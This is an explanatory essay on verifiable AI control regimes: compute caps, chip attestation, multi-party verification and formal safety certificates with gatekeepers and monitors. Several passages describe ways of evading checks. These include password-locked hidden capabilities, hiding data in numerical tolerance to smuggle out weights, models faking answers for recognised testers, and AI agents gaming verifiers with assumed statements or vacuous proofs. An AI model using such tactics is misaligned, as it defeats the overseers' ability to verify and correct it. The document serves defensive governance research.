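# Verifiable control of advanced AI: regimes that many parties can check, and the case for building cooperation on them

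## Background: rules, evidence and formal proof

A control regime for advanced AI is a set of rules on how companies or states may develop and use AI systems, together with the means of checking and enforcing those rules. The proposals examined here are designed to let rivals who do not trust one another each confirm, with their own tools, that the others are following the rules.

Suppose that two companies in different countries each plan to train a larger AI model than any before it, and that people at both worry about what such a model might do. Each would keep its next training run below 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (the usual measure of a run's size) if the other did the same, but neither can see what happens in the other's data centre. A company that keeps to the limit while its rival secretly exceeds it falls behind and is still exposed to the hazards of the rival's model, so both go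 ahead with their larger runs. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described how rivals might all prefer more testing, or might forgo some dangerous kinds of model entirely, and still have no way to verify that competitors are being as cautious. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, make the same point about states. This explanation assumes that each company would hold back if it could confirm that its rival was doing so, and verification would be no use to a company that would race anyway.

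### The parts of a control regime

An agreement between the two companies would need a rule (no run above 10²⁶ operations) and a list of the parties it binds, which might be the companies or the governments with authority over them. It would also need evidence, such as daily records of what each chip did, somebody to check that evidence, and a consequence for any party that breaks the rule. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides agreements more coarsely, into rules, an institution and technical mechanisms, and analyses only the mechanisms. Much of the technical literature does the same, so one can read a great deal about chips and sensors without learning who would act on a violation.

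Baker and colleagues borrow the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover claims to be following the rule and supplies evidence, which the verifier checks. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a party can be both at once, since each state may have to demonstrate its own compliance while examining that of its peers. Shavit assumes the prover is a "covert adversary", which may gain from breaking the rule but will try to do so only if it can still appear compliant.

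Arms-control diplomats also distinguish monitoring from verification. Monitoring means gathering data that bear on an obligation. Ifft explains in *Witness for the Prosecution* that verification is the judgement, made at the political level, of whether a party is meeting that obligation. An inspector who counts 40,000 chips in a building that should hold 30,000 is monitoring. The surplus may be a breach, a clerical error or a dispute about which chips the treaty covers, but the inspector does not decide which. Ifft notes that inspection teams may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", which makes their work in the field less confrontational. A panel of government experts reporting to the United Nations (2007) defined verification more broadly, to include collecting and analysing information as well as making the judgement, but still left final responsibility for the judgement with states.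 Engineers who write about AI tend to use "verification" for the technical process alone.

Enforcement is the response to a finding of non-compliance. The United Nations panel held that verification deters only where breaches have clear and assured consequences. Those consequences may not follow even when verification has worked. In 2003 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, reported North Korea's non-compliance to the Security Council and the General Assembly. Neither body had acted when Ifft wrote, around 2005. A finding must also come early enough for the other parties to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argues that the time to respond shrinks during a pause on frontier AI, because a secret project needs less time to reach the frozen frontier as computing power grows.

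AI hardware can combine verifying compliance with enforcing it. A chip that physically cannot run an unapproved workload does both at once, which gives considerable power to whoever grants the approvals. Baker and colleagues therefore urge caution with such devices and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action.

### What there is to check

A modern AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training sets the weights. The model produces outputs for a batch of examples, and a program measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. A large run repeats this step thousands or millions of times. Developers spread the work over thousands of specialised processors, called AI chips, which exchange partial results over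 very fast connections. Chips linked this way form a cluster, and a data centre is the building that houses them, with their power supply and cooling.

After training, the model's weights are stored in a file. Running the model to answer users is called inference, and it needs much less traffic between chips than training does. Anyone who obtains the weights can copy them without leaving a trace, as Shavit concedes, and can run them on hardware no inspector has seen.

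Training on the largest scale is harder to hide, because it takes many chips and a long time. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed and a run keeps it 40 per cent busy, ten thousand such chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and need about 290 days to reach the limit of 10²⁶ operations. Thirty thousand need a little over three months. A verifier who knows how many chips a company has can therefore calculate the most computation a run could use in a given time. Even at full speed, ten thousand chips would need about 116 days to reach the limit.

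The arithmetic doesn't show what the chips were computing. Shavit observes that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Testing the products a company sells doesn't help much either. Baker and colleagues point out that such tests miss any model the company uses only internally, and that a dishonest developer might recognise the tester and fake the answers.

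Most proposals nonetheless start from the chips. The main reason, according to Harack and colleagues, is that chips are physical objects, which makes them easier to control verifiably than the data and algorithms that also go into a model. Chip production also depends on a few firms. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, ASML alone builds the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic, and only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. They cite the research group Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, which is a large number to track but not an unreasonable one.

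This approach misses activity below a certain scale. Baker and colleagues consider only "large-scale" activity, meaning thousands of high-end chips used for several months, because monitoring anything smaller would mean intruding on small clusters and even consumer hardware. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that his scheme was useful only if the most dangerous models continued to need large-scale training, and that researchers disagreed about whether they would. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, added that agreements might one day have to focus on inference, or on the further training developers give a model after its main training run.

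Compliance with the rule in the example is also hard to prove because the rule forbids something, and no single document can show that a thing did not happen. Shavit instead proposes that the prover demonstrate what its chips did do. Scher and Thiergart explain that the data centre's operator must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. This accounting provides degrees of confidence. Mathematics can sometimes provide stronger assurance about what a piece of software can and cannot do.

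### Formal proof

Programmers usually gain confidence in software by testing it. But a program that returns the larger of two 64-bit whole numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible input pairs, about 3 × 10³⁸, which is too many to test. Formal verification uses a proof instead. It requires a specification, which states precisely what the program must do, and a model, meaning a mathematical description of how the program's instructions behave when a machine executes them. In this example, the specification is that the result is at least as large as each input and equals one of them. The proof shows that, under the model, the program meets this specification for every pair. There are only two cases to check. If the first number is at least as large as the second, the program returns the first, and otherwise it returns the second. In both cases, the result meets the specification.

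Such a proof is useful only if the specification and the model of the hardware are right. Without the second clause of the specification, a program that always returns the largest number the machine can hold would pass, although it is useless. If the processor has a flaw that the hardware model omits, the proof stays valid but the answer comes out wrong. AI policy can have a problem similar to the incomplete specification. Baker and colleagues note that one could verify beyond doubt that an AI model took fewer than some number of operations to train, and still need a separate analysis of whether that number is relevant to the danger.

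Proofs about real software are long enough for people to make mistakes in them, so a program checks them. This checker can be small, because it only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier lines by one of a short list of permitted steps of inference. A sound checker will reject a faulty proof even if the software that produced the proof is huge and full of bugs, or was written by an adversary. David Dalrymple, who directs the Safeguarded AI programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes code that carries a proof checked by a "trusted kernel" in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He adds that an AI system writing such code would find the check hard to game, because a proof has to hold in all cases, not only those a tester thought of.

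The arrangement is useful because checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. Suppose someone wants to find two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give 8,616,460,799. Trying the odd numbers in turn takes nearly 45,000 divisions before one leaves no remainder. Someone who is given the pair 89,681 and 96,079 needs only one multiplication to check it. The gap widens quickly with size. For well-chosen numbers of six hundred digits, no publicly known method can find the factors on existing computers in any practical time, while the multiplication takes a fraction of a second. The two factors are a proof certificate for the claim that the large number is not prime. A proof certificate is evidence that anyone can check quickly, however hard it was to find. Two rivals can each do the multiplication on their own machines, without having to trust whoever found the factors.

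The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested formal proof in practice in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. In 2013 a team of professional attackers working for the agency broke into the computers of the Unmanned Little Bird, an autonomous Boeing helicopter, and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they liked. Engineers then rebuilt its software around seL4, a microkernel, the small core program that controls what all the other programs on a computer can access. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code and a machine-checked proof that its behaviour matches its specification. In February 2017 the helicopter flew again with a safety pilot aboard, while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems but never affected the safe operation of the aircraft.

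DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025), a promotional document, asserts that proof of correct software "implies someone cannot hack it". *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by the engineers behind seL4, claims much less. It reports that far from all of the helicopter's software rested on mathematical models, and that the field was not ready for work on that scale. The kernel's proofs do not cover information that leaks through the timing of operations. The engineers' security argument for a companion quadcopter assumes the cryptography is correct and excludes radio jamming. Their account is the better guide. The helicopter's security rested on separation, meaning that a corrupted camera program cannot reach the flight controls, and people know how to specify separation exactly.

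### Where the idea came from

Rules that rivals can check predate concerns about AI. Shavit uses the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's inspections under it as a precedent. Centrifuges that produce reactor fuel can also produce material for bombs if they are run longer and in a different configuration, and AI chips pose a similar problem. Harack and colleagues point to the end of the Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of agreements negotiators could realistically consider, and so helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible.

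In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) applied the question to AI companies, asking, among other things, how a developer could verify that its competitors would follow best practices and not cut corners to gain an advantage. They catalogued ways to support "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely. They distinguished this approach from formal verification, which seeks certainty under stated assumptions, and expected most claims about AI to fall short of certainty. Much of what is now called AI verification is likewise evidence rather than formal proof.

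Three years later Shavit proposed a way to verify one such claim, that nobody had carried out a forbidden training run. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, developers would keep a transcript of each run for inspectors to match against the snapshots, and governments would track chips from the factory onwards. Guaranteed safe AI, a programme proposed in 2024, aimed to prove that an AI system keeps to a safety specification, relative to a mathematical description of its surroundings. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, also dates from 2024. It was a proposed tamper-protected processor beside each AI chip that would check and enforce rules. Scher and Thiergart thought at the time that engineers could design and test one version of it in under two years, though they judged that the great majority of the mechanisms they surveyed needed years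 of research. By mid-2026 *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper in the proceedings of a leading machine-learning conference, described AI verification as a recently emerged research agenda with a technical and a governance side. Its method records what passes in and out of a known cluster and does not address undeclared chips.

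## What makes a regime checkable by many parties

If the two companies agree to stay below 10²⁶ operations, each has to convince the other, and probably two governments, that it is complying. None of them would accept a check that runs on a rival's software. Multi-party verifiability means that each of several distrustful parties can use tools it trusts to check compliance. It depends on six conditions. Cryptographers already use two of them, completeness and soundness, to describe proof systems. The other four are confidentiality, authenticity, independence and coverage. They matter because the party proving compliance is a company or a state that has secrets and suppliers, and may have an undeclared facility.

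### The six conditions

Completeness means that a party passes the check if it follows the rule. Suppose a verifier sends every AI chip a cryptographic query every few seconds and treats silence as tampering. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates, from failure rates Meta reported for one large training run, that a cluster of 200,000 chips suffers about 96 unexpected failures a day. Each failure would lead the verifier to accuse an honest operator of tampering.

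Soundness means that a party that breaks the rule will fail the check with a known probability. This is simple to work out when inspectors sample at random. For example, 3,200 challenges catch a prover who misreports one record in a thousand about 96 per cent of the time. Software can be unsound in less obvious ways. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes AI agents building programs that check the answers of automated solvers. In one test, a deliberate swap of two instructions made a checker print "verified" for every proof it rejected. The altered program still passed formal verification, which did not cover the step that prints the result.

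Completeness and soundness are hard to maximise together. An AI model rerun on the same input may give slightly different numbers, because chips round differently when they add in a different order, so a verifier who replays a model's answers has to tolerate small discrepancies. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* considers a worst case in which a dishonest operator of 200,000 chips could hide 40 million bits a second in that tolerance, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Philipp's checkers can err towards strictness, since rejecting a correct proof only leaves a true result uncertified, but a treaty inspector who rejected a correct answer would be accusing an innocent state.

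Confidentiality means the check reveals whether a party complied and nothing else of value. Harack and colleagues imagine a verifier using a secret test to find out whether a rival's model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, which would expose a weakness in the rival's armed forces. The verifier also needs to keep its test questions secret, because a prover that sees them beforehand can train its model to pass.

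Authenticity means that the evidence concerns the system actually in use. Ammann notes in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for ARIA's programme, that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe it is about the system in question. Philipp found a solver that produced valid proofs about a problem other than its input. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes a similar failure in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. An agent with a valid certificate can run any model, sign the output and pass every cryptographic check, because the signature establishes who sent the output but not which model produced it.

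An outsider can sometimes check ordinary software for tampering by recompiling the source code and comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), no independent party can recompute an AI model to detect tampering in this way.

Verifiers are independent if none of their results depends on the tools of the prover or of another verifier. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a prototype platform that issues records of training jobs, all signed with a single key. Anyone who stole that key could fool every organisation that checks the records. Separate mechanisms give much more protection than extra verifiers who rely on the same key. Harack and colleagues calculate that a cheat with a 20 per cent chance of evading one mechanism and a 5 per cent chance of evading another has only a 1 per cent chance of evading both, if the mechanisms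 are fully independent. The calculation doesn't hold if both mechanisms depend on the same key, because stealing it would defeat both.

Coverage means that the checks reach undeclared activity. A company could supply flawless records from every data centre on its list and train the forbidden model in a building that isn't on it. Baker and colleagues split the problem into accounting for everything that known data centres do, and establishing that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. Better records from declared sites help only with the accounting. To look for undeclared sites, a verifier needs other information, such as where a country's electricity goes.

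The party being checked needs assurances of its own. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) set out what each side should be able to trust about the proposed chip-side device. The owner must know that no later update can turn the device into a tool for covert surveillance, and that the device will block computations only under openly disclosed rules. The governing authority must know that its limits hold even if the owner has secret help from a foreign government.

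### Transparency, trusted auditors, intelligence and private evidence

A developer that publishes its model's weights is very transparent and gives up all confidentiality over them, but nobody can tell from the weights alone how much computation the training took or whether the developer keeps a stronger model to itself. Verification can establish more than publication does while revealing much less. Harack and colleagues suggest that a mechanism that demonstrated compliance without revealing anything else might involve no trade-off between transparency and security.

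An audit by one trusted third party could satisfy every condition except independence. If both companies admit inspectors from a respected laboratory in a neutral country, each receives an answer but has checked only that it came from the laboratory. If one company bribes or infiltrates the laboratory, the other has no independent way to detect it.

Unilateral intelligence has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A state can photograph a rival's construction sites with its own satellites and may find buildings the rival did not declare. But Harack and colleagues doubt that spying can provide reliable, continuing access to the details of every computation in a rival's data centres. Third parties also find intelligence harder to verify, according to Baker and colleagues. An agency that explains how it knows something may lose its source. And a state that is wrongly suspected cannot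 clear itself unless it cooperates.

Some evidence convinces one recipient and nobody else. Suppose a prover and a verifier share a secret key, and the prover uses it to compute a short tag for every record it sends. The verifier knows that a tagged record is genuine, because only the two of them could have made the tag and the verifier knows it did not make it. An outsider cannot rule out that the verifier forged the record. If the prover instead signs each record with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, the record convinces the outsider as well. Cryptographers call evidence "publicly verifiable" when anyone can check it. When it convinces only a chosen recipient, they call that recipient a "designated verifier".

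A prover may well prefer designated evidence, since a rival gains little by leaking it. A regime could give each of twenty states its own designated evidence, and each could then check compliance for itself. But if one state reported a violation, the other nineteen could not tell its genuine records from forged ones. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) accepts a comparable limit in a scheme for checking AI workflows that run on many owners' machines, where a challenge gives the challenger a "local diagnostic" but does not produce a shared verdict. Evidence that convinces only its holder may be enough for a state deciding whether to stay in an agreement, but collective enforcement needs public evidence.

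Onlookers also need evidence that random checks are random. If one verifier chooses which records to inspect, an onlooker may suspect that it warned the prover. The onlooker can remove this doubt by taking part in the choice. Each party picks a random number and publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the number without disclosing it. They then reveal the numbers and combine them bit by bit. If even one party chose at random and kept its number secret until then, nobody could have predicted the result. A party might refuse to reveal its number after seeing the others, so the rules must penalise refusal. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses a two-party version of this "coin flip" to fill parts of network messages where either side could otherwise hide information.

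### What the chips computed, and how the system will behave

People often confuse claims about a past computation with claims about an AI system's future behaviour. A company might claim that it trained a model on certain data with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, or that the model will not help a user build a weapon, whatever the user types. A regime can meet all six conditions for claims about computation without establishing anything about behaviour.

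Baker and colleagues treat these as separate tasks. They argue that much of the work is the same whatever the rule, because a verifier who knows exactly which model, data and code a developer used can run any test on them. This is true, but the result of a test is itself a fact about a computation. If many parties confirmed that a model answered 12 of 100 dangerous questions on a given day, they still could not conclude that it is unable to answer the other 88.

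Verifiers can be right about everything they check and still miss a dangerous model. Harack and colleagues describe a case in which a developer trains a model whose dangerous abilities appear only when the user enters a password. The training run could stay under the limit, with every chip accounted for and no hidden data centre, and verifiers who tested the model without the password would find it unremarkable. It is unclear whether even skilled people with full access would discover the hidden abilities without extensive experiments, such as running the developer's training algorithm on clean data to see how capable the resulting models should be.

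A limit on computation is partly meant to avoid this problem. Harack and colleagues suggest capping models somewhat below the smallest size that could pose a significant threat, so that what a password unlocked would matter less. Rivals can then check how much computation a developer uses instead of having to judge how a model will behave. Somebody still has to decide which size is dangerous, and that judgement goes out of date, because a better algorithm, or training data written by a stronger model, may give a developer the same abilities from a smaller run.

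### Four hard cases

The conditions distinguish between arrangements that people might all describe as "independently verified". The table scores four such arrangements, assuming competent people and equipment in each.

| Condition | Auditor the developer chooses and pays | Proof anyone can rerun | Attestation under one chip maker's key | End-to-end verifiable election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
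| Soundness | No stated probability | Yes | While the key is safe | If enough voters check |
| Confidentiality | Yes | Not by default | Yes | Unless key-holders collude |
| Authenticity | Partly | No | While the key is safe | If enough voters check |
| Independence | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Coverage | No | No | No | With an accurate electoral roll |

An auditor chosen and paid by the developer can examine a great deal in confidence, so an honest developer has little to fear from it. But the auditor may lose a client if it reports a violation, and outsiders cannot tell how likely it is to report one. The developer also decides which systems and sites the auditor sees. Having someone else choose and pay the auditor would improve its incentives, but everyone would still have to trust one firm's findings.

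A machine-checked proof has almost the opposite strengths. Harack and colleagues warn that digital evidence is usually only as credible as all the hardware and software behind it. They make an exception for some cryptographic proofs, which require a verifier to trust only its own computer. A proof about a program can come close to that if the checker is small enough for each party to build its own. Parties normally need to see the program to check the proof, so the prover loses confidentiality unless it uses a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true and reveals nothing more. Completeness is only partial because a program may be safe even if no one can find a proof. The proof also does not show which program the data centre is running, or whether there is another data centre.

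Attestation fills part of that gap. When a chip starts up, it computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a private key built into the chip. The manufacturer uses its own key to certify that the chip is genuine. A distant verifier can check both signatures and learn which software is running without seeing it. But every verifier relies on the same manufacturer. If the manufacturer's government can obtain its key, it can forge attestations that pass everybody's checks, and a rival state has no second source to compare them against. Older chips without the feature and undeclared chips send no attestations.

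An end-to-end verifiable election comes closest to meeting all six. In one common design, a voting machine encrypts the voter's choice and gives her a tracking code. She can either cast the ballot or have the machine open the encryption to show that it recorded her choice correctly. An opened ballot does not count, and she starts again. The machine has no way to predict which ballots voters will challenge, so recording any vote incorrectly risks exposure. Officials publish all the encrypted ballots, and each voter can look for her code. The officials add up the votes without decrypting them. Several key-holders then jointly decrypt only the total and publish a zero-knowledge proof that they did it correctly. Anyone can write a program to check the sum and the proof. The voter has private assurance that the machine recorded her choice, but she cannot use the code to sell her vote because it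 does not reveal how she voted.

Elections show that secrecy and public checking are compatible, even among parties who want each other to lose. But elections have two advantages that AI regimes lack. An electoral roll sets a limit on how many ballots there should be, while there is no complete, trusted list of the world's AI chips. Voters whose ballots disappear also have a reason to look for them, whereas if a company leaves a training run out of its records, the only people who know about it may be the ones hiding it.

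### Who checks the checker

Every check relies on some program or device, which a suspicious rival will want checked too. Anyone who believes a report from a data centre is trusting the application that produced it, the operating system, the chips, the memory and the network equipment, as well as the factories that made the hardware. A party's root of trust is the component or key that it accepts as reliable without further checks. Rivals can have different roots of trust, but neither should have to rely on one that the other controls.

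Philipp's project pushed the regress a long way back in software. The AI agents used a verification tool called Verus to prove their fast checkers correct. Verus relies on a solver called z3, one of the programs that people were not supposed to have to trust once they had the checkers. So the agents modified z3 to issue a certificate for each answer and ran all 3,726 certificates, from the checkers and 17 example programs, through the checkers. A published list contains what people must still trust, including compilers, part of Verus, the programs that read input files, and the specifications. No tool can establish that a specification expresses what people meant. Reviewers examined one especially delicate specification six times and rejected it four times, although it had passed all the automated tests every time.

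Publishing a checker's design lets every party, and outsiders with no stake in the agreement, search it for flaws. Harack and colleagues suggest paying bounties to those who find them. The parties must still trust that somebody competent looked, and that the installed device matches the published design. That match is very hard to confirm for an advanced chip, which has tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers, because there is no known way to image them all without destroying the chip.

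Each party can also build its own checker and compare results. Harack and colleagues propose that the prover, the verifier and a third party could each supply a device that records the same network traffic, with an alarm if the records differ. A backdoor in one device would then not be enough to falsify the record undetected. The builders would still share a specification, however, and could all inherit its mistakes. Keeping the builders independent is also difficult in practice. The agents that wrote Philipp's second set of checkers had read the theories behind the first.

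*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* applies the same idea to hardware. The prover and the verifier supply separate processors, and passive splitters copy the light in the optical fibres, so each side can watch what the other's equipment sends but cannot interfere. Neither side needs to trust the other's processors, but both need to trust the optics and be sure that no data leave the building by another route. The complete design has not yet been tested in practice.

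If the parties cannot inspect chips without destroying them, they can pick some at random and dismantle them layer by layer under a microscope. This might not produce a usable map of the most advanced chips. The chips that remain in use go unexamined, and there is no known way to prove that two chips are identical. Sampling is therefore a good defence against a cheat who must alter thousands of chips, but not against one who needs only a single altered chip inside a protected cluster. Unless the parties draw the sample together, they must also trust whoever draws it.

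Rivals could instead design and manufacture the checking equipment jointly, with engineers from each side watching every step. This would be hard for leading AI chips, because their makers guard the production process closely. A device that records network traffic can use older manufacturing methods, which makes joint production more realistic. Each side then has to trust that its own engineers would have noticed any sabotage, and rely on seals and cameras to show that nobody has altered the device since.

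## Proofs that an AI system keeps to a safety specification

A mathematical proof about an AI system might show how it will behave in the future, whereas records of past computations do not, however many parties can check them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of research programmes, called guaranteed safe AI, that aim at such proofs. Its 17 authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark.

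### World model, specification and verifier

Under their definition, a guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee that depends on three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, and supplies evidence such as a proof certificate. The specification must also encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

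A safety proof needs a world model because most dangers lie in the outcomes of a system's actions. A developer can prove from a heating program alone that it never chooses a setting above 30 degrees. To prove that the house never gets hotter than 30 degrees, the developer also needs a model of the boiler, the walls and the weather.

Human behavior is much harder to model than a machine such as a boiler. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model can list everything a person might do, rather than predict what they will do. The verifier then has to show that the specification holds in every case. Engineers can also use rigorous models for a system's sensors and looser ones for its interactions with people.

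### A certificate worked through

Suppose an AI system operates the drain of a water tank. Each minute that the AI is in charge, the water rises one centimetre with probability 0.4 and falls one centimetre with probability 0.6. These probabilities are the world model. The water starts at its normal level, 0, and the tank overflows at level 10. (To keep the arithmetic simple, the level can fall without limit.) The specification is that the chance of the tank ever overflowing must be below 2 per cent.

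Watching the tank cannot settle this, because "ever" has no end. The certificate is a formula that gives each level x a score:

V(x) = 1.5^(x − 10)

The score is 1 at level 10 and about 0.017 at level 0. The verifier has to confirm that the score is never negative, that it is at least 1 where the tank overflows, and that its expected value a minute from now is never higher than its value now. The last condition takes one line. A rise multiplies the score by 1.5 and a fall divides it by 1.5, so the expected score a minute from now is the present score times

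0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 ÷ 1.5 = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1

This holds at every level, so the expected score never changes.

If we stop each run when the water reaches level 10, or after a million minutes if it has not done so, the expected score at that moment is still V(0), or about 0.017. Every run that overflowed has a score of 1 and no run has a negative score, so if more than 1.7 per cent of runs overflowed, the average would exceed 0.017. The chance of overflowing is therefore at most about 1.7 per cent. The same argument works for any number of minutes, so the bound holds for all time and the tank meets its specification.

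If the true probability of a rise is 0.45, the chance of an overflow is (0.45 ÷ 0.55)^10, or about 13 per cent, nearly eight times the limit in the certificate. The proof is still valid, but it assumes that the water rises less often than it does.

A more cautious engineer could claim only that the probability of a rise is never above 0.45, though it may vary from minute to minute. Replacing 1.5 with 11/9 in the formula gives a valid certificate for every such tank, with a bound of about 13 per cent. That is too weak to prove that the tank meets the 2 per cent specification, although the tank does meet it if the true probability is 0.4. The engineer would have to collect enough data to justify a lower limit than 0.45, or fit a better drain.

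### Levels of verification

Few systems are as simple as the tank, so verifiers often have to settle for weaker evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the kinds of evidence on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests, comparable across systems |
| 3 | Test templates with randomly chosen details |
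| 4 | Automated search for failures, using each response to choose the next input |
| 5 | The same search, with access to the system's internal states |
| 6 | Probabilistic methods that would cover every input if they ran for ever |
| 7 | Level 6 combined with a search of internal states |
| 8 | Level 7 with a known limit on what a finite run has left uncovered |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
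| 10 | Level 9 with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They think strong guarantees need Level 8 or above. The tank's certificate is at Level 10. Level 9 is enough for a formal proof, because people then need to understand only the checker, which can be a few hundred lines long. Levels 6 and 7 guarantee the right answer only eventually, so they are little use to a treaty partner who has to decide by a deadline.

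Developers of general-purpose models mostly rely on methods from the lower half of the scale. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

### The gatekeeper

A gatekeeper lets an AI system act only when its actions have a certificate. Dalrymple centred the original thesis of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, first published in February 2024, on this idea. Experts in a field first write a world model and specify what must not happen, with help from AI models adapted for the purpose. In electricity supply, for example, they would model the grid. Every later step depends on these documents, so teams of people have to audit them.

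Developers then turn a powerful general model into a specialised neural network that is easier to prove things about. Another AI model searches for a proof that, with this network in control, the chance of a blackout stays below the agreed limit. A formally verified checker accepts or rejects the proof. If the search instead finds a case where the network breaks the specification, developers can add that case to its training and try again.

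Proving in advance that a network is safe in every possible situation may take an impossible amount of computation. A fast verifier can instead be placed between the network and the switches it controls, to check each action before letting it through. The verifier then has to deal only with situations that arise.

A deployed system also needs a monitor, which compares incoming data with the world model, and a backup controller, because switching the AI off may be dangerous, as it would be in a moving car. The backup performs less well in normal conditions but has stronger guarantees over a wider range of conditions. In the tank example, if the level rose to 5, the chance of overflow would be 13 per cent according to the original certificate, and a simple backup could take over and open the drain fully.

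An error in the world model is harder to detect. A monitor that counts rises in the water level needs roughly 900 minutes of data to distinguish a probability of 0.45 from 0.40 with much confidence. When a tank with the higher probability overflows, it takes about 100 minutes on average. The backup therefore has to respond to a dangerous water level without waiting for statistical evidence against the model.

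Limiting how long an approval lasts reduces this risk. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps will hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of one in 10,000, this minimum probability is about 90 per cent over 1,000 steps but 37 per cent over 10,000 steps, which a controller making ten decisions a second completes in under 17 minutes.

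One proposed application is an AI system that allocates work in a data centre, under a specification that includes legal caps on computation. A gatekeeper could refuse any allocation that would take a training run past 10²⁶ operations. This specification would be much easier to write than one for a chatbot, because it limits a quantity that can be counted.

### Why a certificate suits many checkers

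Rivals who distrust each other can each run a certificate's proof through their own checker and read the world model and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this to help parties coordinate with very little trust. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the framework, pointed out in an online discussion of its limits that even an untrusted AI in an untrusted country could supply the proof.

A certificate also helps rivals pinpoint where they disagree. If one of them doubts that the water rises with probability 0.4, it can take its own measurements and recalculate the bound with its own estimate, say 0.45. With a conventional safety audit, it might know only that it distrusts the auditor's conclusion.

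Checking may also take less work with each new AI system, because the specifications and proof methods can be reused, whereas a full set of safety tests takes roughly as much work for the tenth system as for the first. Reuse would therefore reduce the temptation to skip the check.

But the checkers are not fully independent, because they all rely on the same world model. If that model is wrong, twenty states can each rerun the proof and make the same mistake. The original ARIA thesis calls the audited models a "root of trust" for this reason. Parties who want independent assurance need their own evidence about the world as well as their own proof checkers.

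### What AI and engineers could prove by 2026

AI systems have become much better at finding proofs. In 2024 Omohundro reported that several experts expected them to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. Ammann cites a November 2025 paper in *Nature* on an AI system that does Olympiad-level mathematics in a formal language. Software verification is following. Benchmarks still include collections of short programming problems, one of which has 208, but *Vero* (2026) concerns whether AI agents can build entire verified software repositories, and *SWE-Proof* (2026) whether they can fix real faults with machine-checked proofs. These proofs are about mathematics and ordinary programs, where a formal language defines every symbol, but no comparable language defines what it means for a general-purpose model to give safe advice.

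An AI-written proof can also be correct but worthless. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, lets programmers mark a statement as assumed or tell the verifier to skip a section of code. An AI agent rewarded for passing the verifier could use either option instead of proving the code correct. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) is about failures of AI-written verified code, and *Containment Verification* (2026) reports one in detail. The method in the second paper surrounds an AI agent with a software layer that blocks forbidden actions, and proves the layer correct. In one experiment, the proof passed every check even though the running system had no safety monitoring. The checks had not tested whether each safety condition could ever apply, and a condition that no event can trigger is always satisfied.

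Verified software remains small. The seL4 microkernel has about 10,000 lines, and Ammann notes that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size. She also cites a test in which the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, work that might take engineers 2 to 17 weeks, but the model only had to reproduce the toolkit's behaviour, not prove anything about it. Current proof projects tend to choose compact, critical code. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) cites one by the Beneficial AI Foundation on a version of curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library. Verifying such code protects the computers on which a general-purpose model runs, but it does not verify the model's behaviour, which comes from its weights.

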